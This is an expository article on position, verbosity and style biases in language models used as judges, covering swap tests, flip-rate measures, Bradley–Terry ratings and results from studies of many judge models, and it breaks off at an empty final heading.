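# Position, verbosity and style biases in language model judgments

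## How a language model judges answers and what counts as bias

A judge is a language model used to grade answers. It receives a question and one or more answers, then picks the better answer or rates each one. This output is called its verdict. Judges cost much less than human raters and work faster, so developers use them to compare AI systems and to train new ones. A judge is biased when its verdicts tend to depend on something other than the quality of the answers. Position bias depends on the order of the answers in the prompt, verbosity bias on their length, and style bias on their formatting and tone. Citations and claims about what most people prefer can also bias a verdict.

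A complete judging prompt can be very short:

> Which of the two answers below is better? Reply with A, B or tie.
>
> Question: Why do we have leap years?
>
> Answer A: The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so the calendar needs an extra day roughly every four years.
>
> Answer B: To keep the months in step with the Moon.

The verdict should be "A". An answer's slot is its position in the prompt, so the better answer here is in the first slot. Templates in real use can be nearly this short. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reprints one that consists of a news article, two summaries, the question "which summary is better?" and an instruction to skip the explanation.

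In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a fuller prompt for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. They listed six criteria and instructed the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict, with ties allowed. They also told it to ignore the order and length of the answers, though ignoring length conflicts slightly with one of the criteria, "level of detail". Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers alongside the model judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched the human votes 85% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

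The same paper described position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias together. Even GPT-4, the most consistent of its three judges, gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of near-identical pairs when the order of the answers changed. Padding an answer with a reworded list could also make a judge prefer it. Self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own output, is a separate effect because it depends on who wrote the answer.

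### Three formats and what they are for

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. In a listwise comparison, it receives three or more answers and picks the best or ranks them. In the third format, it receives a single answer and gives it a score or a pass/fail mark. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls this format pointwise.

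In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores avoid that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences and may shift more when the judge is replaced. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that a second answer may not exist, in which case single scoring is the only option.

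The format also limits what a verdict can express. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges mark the same 15,406 answers in five formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges mostly gave multiples of five, so the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Accept-or-reject verdicts left answers tied for first place on more than three quarters of the prompts. Pairwise comparison has the opposite problem, because it produces winners even when the answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older judges pairs of good answers whose individual scores differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and the judges still often picked a clear winner.

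The possible biases also depend on the format. When a judge scores one answer at a time, answer order cannot affect the score because there is no other answer to compare. Length and style can affect judgments in all three formats.

Benchmarks such as MT-Bench were an early use of these verdicts, and leaderboards followed. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes a current example, which tests AI systems on work tasks from 44 occupations. The firm has a panel of judges compare the results of 220 tasks in pairs and turns the verdicts into ratings, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers also use judges to supervise other models. Li and colleagues list safety checks and choosing between an agent's possible next steps as examples. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends judges for grading agents' work, but cautions that their verdicts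 vary between runs and need calibration against human graders.

When developers use a judge in training, its biases can affect the model being trained, not just a table of results. Developers may let a judge choose the examples that a new model learns from, or they may train against a reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. In the data-selection experiment by Gondara and colleagues, one judge picked the first-listed of four answers for 67.5% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected if order had no effect. Another picked the last-listed answer for 44.6% of prompts. The researchers trained models on the second judge's choices and did not detect worse performance than in models trained on data from other formats, though their test could only have caught fairly large differences.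 Length bias may be a more serious problem in training than position bias, because a model can learn to write longer answers but cannot learn to change where its answer appears in the judge's prompt.

### Bias, noise and plain error

In this literature, a judge has a bias when something other than quality systematically influences its verdicts, pushing them in a predictable direction over many comparisons. A judge can also be randomly inconsistent or simply wrong without being biased.

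Yagubyan measured inconsistency by having two judges each compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. On one pair 56% did, which was possible because a tie counted as a third outcome. The 13.6% figure combines random noise with any effect of answer order, which changed at random between trials. It is probably high because the answers were deliberately close in quality. Repeating the comparison helps, since the majority verdict from 11 trials matched the majority from all 50 about 95% of the time.

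Rerunning a judge does not reduce its bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun, with a reliability of 0.992 where 1 is perfect. On consistency alone it would have rated among the best, but the share of wins going to the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

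Noise can also look like bias. A typical experiment adds a cue, meaning an irrelevant feature such as a fake citation, and counts how many verdicts change. Some would have changed without the cue, so researchers can subtract the share that changes when they merely repeat the prompt. The remainder is called the excess. This correction may still be too small. *When Noise Fabricates Bias (2026)* describes judges whose settings removed random variation, so that repeating a prompt should change nothing. Their verdicts still changed when the experimenters made meaningless changes to punctuation or informality. Informal wording changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts, while single kinds of noise changed only about 2% of a GPT judge's. For a judge that is sensitive to such changes, a fair baseline is therefore the share of verdicts that change after a different, meaningless edit.

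Zheng and colleagues give an example of a judging error that can be explained without any effect of position, length or tone. A man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 chose $295 and called it correct, writing out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When asked the question alone, it got $280. On ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out independently.

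A single bad verdict rarely shows which of these faults caused it. Telling them apart requires many comparisons and a test that changes one thing at a time.

### Why length is harder to classify than order

Position bias is easier to identify than verbosity or style bias. Swapping two answers doesn't change their text, so a verdict that depends on their order isn't based on quality. Length and style, however, can affect quality. An extra paragraph may contain a warning the reader needs or repeat the previous paragraph, and a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow or break up an argument. A preference for longer answers is therefore verbosity bias only when it exceeds what the added content merits. Style bias is a preference for formatting, tone or polish beyond its value to the reader. Identifying either bias requires someone to judge how much the additions improve the answer.

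People do not always agree on whether an edit changes what a sentence claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims in ways meant to preserve their meaning and asked three annotators whether each edit had changed how much was being claimed. Agreement was complete for reformatted sentences, almost complete for changes of register or word order, 69% for padded sentences and 40% for sentences with added elaboration. The padding was partly at fault because it included phrases such as "as is well known" that assert something new, but agreement did not rise when the researchers filtered those phrases out. After the filtering, one annotator saw a changed claim in 32 of 46 sentences, while the other two saw almost none. The researchers had to drop both padding and elaboration from their measurements.

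What counts as bias also depends on the criterion. Reformatting was harmless in that study because the question was whether a claim went beyond its evidence. If the question were which answer is more useful to someone repairing a bicycle, the same reformatting might deserve credit.

### Three standards for calling a verdict biased

Invariance is the strictest standard in use. The experimenter changes something that should not matter and checks whether the verdict stays the same. The clearest example is the swap test, in which the judge compares the same two answers once in each order. Invariance tests need no correct answer or human raters, but they do need a change that everyone accepts as irrelevant, and people disagree about whether length is irrelevant. A judge that never changes its verdict would also pass every such test, and Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer stuck at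 one reading. They therefore also tested whether judges respond to edits that human annotators agreed did change the claim, such as deleting a hedge or widening "this basin" to "all basins". With cut-offs set so that every judge was stable on at least 90% of the neutral edits, seven judges averaged 94.5% stability but changed their verdict on only 32% of the edits that mattered.

When one answer is correct and the other is not, a judge's choice can be checked against ground truth. JudgeBench consists of such pairs, 350 of them in the version that Norman and colleagues used. A judge that picks a polished wrong answer over a plain right one has made an error, regardless of anyone's taste in style. But many of the questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer, and when both answers are right, correctness doesn't settle which explains the matter better. A biased judge can also score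 well if its bias happens to favor the designated answers. In RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 pairs with a designated better answer, Chen and colleagues found that always preferring the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, which is better than chance.

MT-Bench uses human preference as its standard because it can be applied to open-ended questions. By this standard, a judge is biased if, for example, it rewards length more than people do. But people may themselves reward length too much. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on surface features alone, and it reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Either the voters liked long, well-formatted answers for their own sake or those answers were better, and the researchers say they cannot tell which. Even if a judge matched the voters perfectly, it would therefore be unclear whether it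 was rewarding quality or just length and formatting.

The choice of standard can reverse a conclusion about a judge. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth for agreement with MT-Bench's human votes and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness.

### From verdicts to ratings

Leaderboards need one number per system, and the usual way to get it from wins and losses is the Bradley–Terry model. The model assigns each answer, or each system that writes answers, a strength θ. The chance that i beats j is

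P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

If answer A has strength 1.2 and answer B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and A should win 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, of comparisons. In practice, the strengths are unknown and have to be estimated from the verdicts. If A wins 69 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference is the natural logarithm of 69/31, or about 0.8. With many systems, a program looks for the strengths that make all the verdicts together most probable. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a wider scale, where 0.8 is about 139 points. Only differences between ratings matter, so a leaderboard has to fix one system's rating. Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

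The basic formula doesn't separate quality from bias. If a system writes long answers and the judge rewards length, that reward raises the system's estimated strength. Analysts can add a term for the unwanted influence, and the simplest is a term for slot. Suppose A's real advantage over B is 0.8 and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. With A first, the margin in favour of the first slot is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and A wins 79% of the time. With B first, that margin is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, and A wins only 57% of the time. Half the sum of the two margins is the bonus, 0.5, and half their difference is the real gap, 0.8. Gondara and colleagues use this arithmetic on graded verdicts to separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a slot, which is possible only because they ran the same comparisons in both orders.

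## Tests that show the same two answers in both orders

In a swap test, the judge compares answers X and Y with X first, then again with Y first. Judges usually reply with a position label, "A" for the first answer or "B" for the second, so the experimenter has to match each label to the answer it refers to. A judge that replies "A" and then "B" has picked X both times. If it replies "A" both times, it has picked X once and Y once, so its verdicts contradict each other.

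### Measuring order effects

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree, and position consistency is the share on which they agree. Neither shows which slot the judge favors, so researchers also measure how often the first slot wins in both orders (the primacy rate) and how often the second slot does (the recency rate).

Suppose a judge that cannot declare a tie compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 60 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 30, and whichever comes second on 10. Its choice changes with the order on 40 of the 100 pairs, so its flip rate is 40%.

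Another common measure is |P(first slot wins) − 0.5|, the distance between the first slot's share of wins and an even split. On a consistent pair, the winning answer is in the first slot once and in the second slot once, so the 60 consistent pairs give the first slot 60 wins in 120 calls. The 30 primacy pairs add 60 wins and the 10 recency pairs add none, for a total of 120 wins in 200 calls, or 60%, so the measure is 0.10. If the 40 flipped pairs had split 20/20, the first slot would have won 60 + 40 = 100 of the 200 calls, and the measure would be 0 even though the flip rate would still be 40%.

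Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, introduced a signed measure called preference fairness. If p pairs show primacy and r pairs show recency, its unscaled value is

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

This simplifies to r − p. The researchers scale it so that −1 means the first slot won every time and +1 means the second slot did. In the example, it is (10 − 30)/100 = −0.20.

| Measure | 30 primacy, 10 recency | 20 primacy, 20 recency |
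|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Position consistency | 60% | 60% |
| Primacy rate | 30% | 20% |
| Recency rate | 10% | 20% |
| Preference fairness | −0.20 | 0 |
| \|P(first slot wins) − 0.5\| | 0.10 | 0 |

A zero in the last row does not mean that order has no effect. The judge might favour the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays, or it might be answering partly at random. Without ties, the last measure cannot exceed half the flip rate, because only flipped pairs can move the first slot's share away from half.

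Some papers divide the primacy and recency counts by the number of flipped pairs instead of all pairs. The judge in the example would then have a primacy rate of 75%. Shi and colleagues object to this method because a judge that flipped on only four pairs out of 100, three of them towards the first slot, would have the same rate.

If a judge declares a tie in one order and picks the answer in the first slot in the other, Shi and colleagues count the pair as primacy. Other researchers put such pairs in a separate category, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

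### The first results, from 2023

In one early experiment, the order of the answers determined which of two models won more comparisons. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, on 80 questions in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply, and the higher score won. When ChatGPT was the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. Swapping the order changed the outcome on 66 of the 80 questions.

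GPT-4, by contrast, favored the first answer. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and swapping the order changed the outcome on 37 questions. This happened even though the prompt, taken from an existing evaluation of Vicuna, told the judge not to let order affect its judgment.

Order mattered much less when Vicuna faced Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's win rate was 92.5% in either slot, and only four of the 80 verdicts changed when the order was swapped. ChatGPT's verdicts still changed on 42 of the 80 questions. Verdicts flip mostly when the two answers are similar in quality (see the next section).

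Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that were hard to separate. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was inconsistent on about a third of pairs, favouring whichever answer was shown first on 30.0% of pairs and whichever was shown second on 5.0%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% and favoured the answer shown first on 50.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent on 23.8% and favoured the answer shown first on 75.0%. These rates probably overstate how often the judges would flip on ordinary pairs. A simpler check using two identical answers would have missed the problem, because all three judges correctly declared a tie in that case.

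The researchers then renamed the assistants in the prompt. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, its primacy rate fell to 11.2% and its recency rate rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of its apparent preference for the first slot had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed. An ordinary swap test cannot separate a preference for the slot from a preference for the name, because the name stays with the slot when the answers are swapped.

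A judge's explanation may not reveal the bias. In an example from the same paper, GPT-4 compared two lists of business etiquette tips for Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna, and rated whichever list came first as more detailed. It cited the advice on dress and language when the GPT-3.5 list was first, and the advice on titles and eye contact when the Vicuna list was first. Each list did contain the tips cited, so a reader who saw only one explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

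### Separating position bias from noise

Noise can also make the two verdicts disagree. To separate it from position bias, researchers repeat each prompt unchanged and check whether verdicts differ more often between orders than between repeats.

Shi and colleagues made this comparison in a study of 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, with over 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B, and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, the judges compared 10 models with a human baseline and could declare ties. The researchers ran a sample of the prompts three times each at temperature 1, which leaves random variation in the judge's replies. For each prompt, they measured the share of the three verdicts that matched the most common one, and they called the average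 share repetition stability.

Most of the judges scored above 0.85, but a judge choosing at random between two options would average 0.75 over three trials. The best judges scored 0.95 or more, which is strong evidence that noise did not cause most of their flips. The table gives results for six of the 15 judges. A positive preference fairness score means that the judge favoured the second slot.

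| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, DevBench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 18% | 17% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 18% | 24% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 20% | 11% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 24% | 20% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 30% | 31% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
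| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 43% | 77% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case, because its verdicts almost never changed when the researchers repeated a prompt but changed on 24% of MT-Bench pairs when they swapped the answers. GPT-4's stability of 0.97 over three trials means that any two repeats disagreed about 6% of the time, compared with a flip rate of 18%. Claude 3 Haiku's repeats disagreed about 22% of the time, so noise could account for a good part of its 43% flip rate.

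The direction of the bias varied between tasks as well as between judges. GPT-4 had almost no position bias on MT-Bench but modestly favoured the answer shown first on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also nearly balanced on MT-Bench but favoured the answer shown second on DevBench. A developer who measured either judge's bias on chat questions would therefore have learned little about its bias on software tasks.

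Repetition only helps if the order stays fixed between repeats, and Yagubyan's study did not keep it fixed. Setting the temperature to 0, which should remove most random variation, reduced the disagreement between trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to small irregularities in how the provider's servers run the model, but order could be another cause. One question still had a 50% disagreement rate at temperature 0, which is about what random ordering would produce if the verdict depended entirely on the answers' positions.

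### Results from judges of 2026

Norman and colleagues published the broadest recent test in June 2026. They ran 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They ran 17 of the judges three to five times on each pair in MT-Bench and JudgeBench, covering both orders, with caching turned off so that each repeat was a fresh call.

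On MT-Bench, the share of wins that went to the answer shown first differed from one half by between 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B), with a median of 0.045. In the table below, reliability means agreement between repeated runs.

| Judge | Reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |
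| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest reliability scores of the 17 judges and the two highest position bias scores of all 21. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias score was only 0.020 because its flips did not strongly favour one slot, similar to the 20/20 case in the worked example. It was also the least reliable of the 17, so noise probably caused some of its flips.

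The position bias scores need some caution because nine of the 17 judges scored higher than their flip rates would allow if there were no ties. Qwen's flip rate of 18.9%, for example, would limit its score to about 0.095, but it scored 0.192. Ties are a likely explanation, since MT-Bench allows them and the paper does not explain how the researchers counted them. If a tie counts as a loss for the first slot, a judge that declares many ties will seem to lean towards the second slot even if it has no bias. The flip rates are safer evidence, and they support the same conclusion about Qwen. Its verdicts barely changed between repeats but changed on nearly one pair in five when the answers were swapped.

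Norman and colleagues predicted that three models designed to reason before answering would all score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. These scores are a weak test of whether reasoning helps, because the researchers had switched reasoning off or cut it to a minimum to keep conditions similar for all judges. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small reasoning allowance and Gemini 2.5 Flash had none, which may explain some of the large gap between their scores.

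A judge can look fairly balanced in one study and extremely biased in another. In October 2026, Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders (*BayesJudge*). The judges had to reply with a single letter, could declare a tie and ran at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to balanced, at 68 to 38.

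Zhang and colleagues estimated a slot bonus for each judge from these verdicts, using a model similar to the Bradley–Terry model with a term for order. The estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 implies that when two summaries are equally good and the judge does not declare a tie, the second one wins about 99% of the time. The figure is about 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers also proved that estimating this bonus requires verdicts from both orders.

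On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 12.3% and a position bias score of only 0.041. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and pairs, and nobody has tested which difference matters most. Requiring a one-letter reply could have made the bias worse, and many of the summaries may have been close in quality. A low score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be fair on another. The same caution applies to a 2026 test, covered later, in which position bias nearly disappeared.

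More accurate judges tend to flip less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The smallest Qwen3 model flipped on 32.0% of pairs, while the MiniMax releases flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

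Part of that correlation follows from arithmetic. When one answer is correct and a judge picks a different winner in each order, it is right once and wrong once, so every flip pulls its average accuracy towards 50%. The eight judges also came from only two families, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that higher accuracy causes less bias. Newer releases did not reliably flip less, and MiniMax M2.7, the newest of the four judges in its family, had the highest flip rate among them.

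### What a flipped verdict proves

A flip proves that the judge made at least one error, because swapping the answers does not change their quality. If the two answers are equally good, both verdicts were wrong. The flip rate therefore sets a minimum error rate without an answer key or human raters. If 40% of pairs flip, at least 20% of all verdicts are wrong, since each pair gets two verdicts.

When the two verdicts conflict, the test cannot show which was right. Knowing the direction of the judge's bias does not help much, because if a judge leans towards the second slot and picks it both times, both verdicts are equally suspect. Some evaluators treat such a pair as a tie, one of the corrections covered later, but the judge may have failed to detect that one answer was better.

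A consistent verdict can also be wrong. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on about 34% of pairs and had a flip rate of 25%. If it was about equally accurate in both orders, flips would account for roughly 13 of those 34 percentage points. It would then have picked the wrong answer in both orders on the other 21% or so of pairs, which a swap test would count as consistent.

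## Swap tests sorted by how close the answers are

Swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict most often when the answers are about equally good. In the 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 changed its verdict far more often when comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT than when comparing Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca. A simple model accounts for this pattern and helps explain why studies published in 2026 disagree about whether judges still have position bias.

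### A threshold model

Suppose a judge rates each answer's quality, then adds a bonus b to the rating of whichever answer is in the first slot. A negative b favours the second slot. The judge picks the answer in the first slot when its lead in quality before the bonus, plus b, is above zero. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the lead but leaves b unchanged.

| Quality of X minus quality of Y | b | X shown first | Y shown first | Outcome |
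|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, X wins | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, X wins | Consistent |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, Y wins | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, Y wins | Consistent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, X wins | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, Y wins | First slot wins twice |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, Y wins | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, X wins | Second slot wins twice |

The winner changes exactly when the quality gap is smaller than the bonus, or |gap| < |b|. The flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as on the judge. A judge with a bonus of 0.5 would never flip if every gap were above 0.5, and always flip if every gap were below it.

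Real judges are less exact, so statisticians use a version in which the lead plus b sets the probability of picking the first slot. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a term for order, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for ranking systems. *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver for the idea. With b at 0.5 and two independent replies, a judge would flip on 53% of pairs with no gap, 46% with a gap of 0.8 and 10% with a gap of 3.

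However, a noisy judge with no bonus would produce almost the same curve, flipping on 50% of pairs with no gap and 9% of pairs with a gap of 3, so more flips on close pairs are not by themselves evidence of position bias. The direction of the flips is better evidence, because noise alone would split them evenly between the slots. With no gap and b at 0.5, the first slot would win in both orders on 39% of pairs and the second slot on 14%.

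*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* supports the threshold idea with typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Across most of the paper's bias tests, including the order swap, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. These probabilities reflect how close the judge rated the answers, which may differ from how close they actually were.

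### When the judge's own verdicts define the gap

Shi and colleagues found that consistency rises with the quality gap, for every judge and on both of their benchmarks, though many individual results fell far from the trend. They had no outside measure of quality, so they worked it out from the judge's verdicts. For each model that a judge compared with the fixed opponent, they calculated

win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × consistent ties + ½ × inconsistent pairs) / all pairs

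and defined the gap as the distance between this win rate and one half.

Part of the relationship follows from that formula. Suppose a model faces the opponent on ten questions and the judge prefers the model every time, in both orders. The win rate is 100% and the gap is 0.5. If the judge instead flips on four of the ten questions, the win rate falls to (6 + 2)/10, or 80%, and the gap to 0.3, although the answers are the same. Without ties, the gap can never exceed half the consistency, so a gap of 0.4 means the judge was consistent on at least 80% of pairs.

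Under this formula, consistency can be high even when the gap is small. If the judge preferred the model in both orders on five questions and the opponent in both orders on the other five, the gap would be zero and the consistency perfect. But low consistency near a gap of zero is ambiguous. The answers may have been equally good, or a strongly biased judge may have flipped so often that a real difference disappeared from the win rate.

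### When people measure the gap

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided this problem by using two sets of texts that people had already rated. CLEAR contains excerpts from school texts, which teachers had compared in pairs, choosing the one that students would find easier to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. The researchers took 200 texts from each set and had six fairly small judges compare pairs of them in both orders. They then sorted the pairs by how far apart the human ratings were.

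In both sets, all six judges were more consistent on the quarter of pairs whose answers were farthest apart than on the quarter whose answers were closest. The table also shows what share of each judge's flips favoured the first slot.

| Judge | CLEAR: closest quarter | CLEAR: farthest quarter | CLEAR: flips to first slot | ASAP: closest quarter | ASAP: farthest quarter | ASAP: flips to first slot |
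|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 94% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

GPT-5.4-mini's results on CLEAR fit the threshold model well. Its consistency rose from 66% to 96% as the gaps widened, and nearly all its flips were towards the same slot. GPT-5.4-nano's flips on CLEAR were split much more evenly between the two slots, so noise probably caused many of them. Gemma 3 4B still flipped on more than half of the farthest CLEAR pairs, always towards the first slot, as if its bonus for that slot were larger than most of the gaps in the collection.

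The bonus also changed with the task. GPT-5.4-mini strongly favoured the first slot when comparing school texts and the second slot when comparing essays, as did both Ministral models. A single value of b can therefore describe a judge only on one task with one prompt.

A study of scientific papers found a much weaker link. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, used 5,000 pairs of conference submissions with different scores from human reviewers. They gave a language model long summaries of both papers and asked whether the second was superior in some respect, such as theoretical rigour, repeating this for 20 possible explanations of the score difference. After swapping the papers, the judgments were consistent 77% of the time. The fitted line was

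consistency = 0.74 + 0.01 × difference in review score

so an extra review point went with about one percentage point more consistency. The effect was statistically significant, but score differences explained only 1.5% of the variation in consistency.

This is weaker evidence against the threshold model than it looks. Bao and colleagues excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than one standard deviation, which are the pairs where the threshold model predicts most flips. The score difference was also a poor measure of the gap the judge had to detect. One paper may score much higher overall than another without being more rigorous, so the two would still be close on a question about rigour.

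### How much a flip costs a ranking

Many people use judges to get a ranking and care little about any single verdict. Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little damage to a ranking, and that the usual flip rate is misleading because it gives all pairs equal weight.

The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If two texts differ in strength by Δ, the logarithms of their chances of winning differ by |Δ|, so reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, which the ranking program maximises, by |Δ|. When Δ is 0.1, the stronger text should win 52.5% of the time, and a win for the weaker text lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.1 compared with a win for the stronger one. When Δ is 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and a win for the weaker text lowers the log-likelihood by 3, or 30 times as much.

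The researchers simulated judges that all matched a human's choices 60% of the time but made their mistakes on different pairs. The judges whose mistakes fell mostly on far pairs produced much worse rankings. The researchers also tested six real judges on two sets of texts and compared each of the 12 resulting rankings with the human ranking. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the farthest quarter of pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. The last two correlations were not statistically significant.

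The overall flip rate can be a poor guide to how closely a judge's ranking matches the teachers' ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of CLEAR pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their correlations with the teachers' ranking were similar, at 0.68 and 0.69. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano, but its correlation was 0.83.

Twelve results are too few to rule out a moderate link between overall consistency and ranking accuracy, and 0.56 would be a substantial correlation if it held in a larger sample. The argument also relies on judging every pair in both orders, so that a flip gives each text one win and counts as a tie. If one text is always shown first, the bonus for its position doesn't cancel out. When Gondara and colleagues had judges compare each pair of candidates only once, in listing order, slot bias changed which answers ranked highest.

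The argument is weakest when the systems being ranked are nearly equal, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose system A is ahead of system B by 0.1, and the judge's bonus for the first slot is 0.5. If B is always shown first, its margin is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and B wins 60% of comparisons despite being weaker. Showing both orders removes this error, but each flipped pair provides no information about which system is better. If half the pairs flip, a leaderboard would need many more questions to separate A from B.

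Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more for such leaderboards. How much more they matter depends on the questions, because systems with equal overall strength can still differ in how well they answer a particular question. For example, two systems might each fail badly on a different tenth of the questions. Those questions would produce far pairs, which even a biased judge could get right.

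### Similar wording and similar quality

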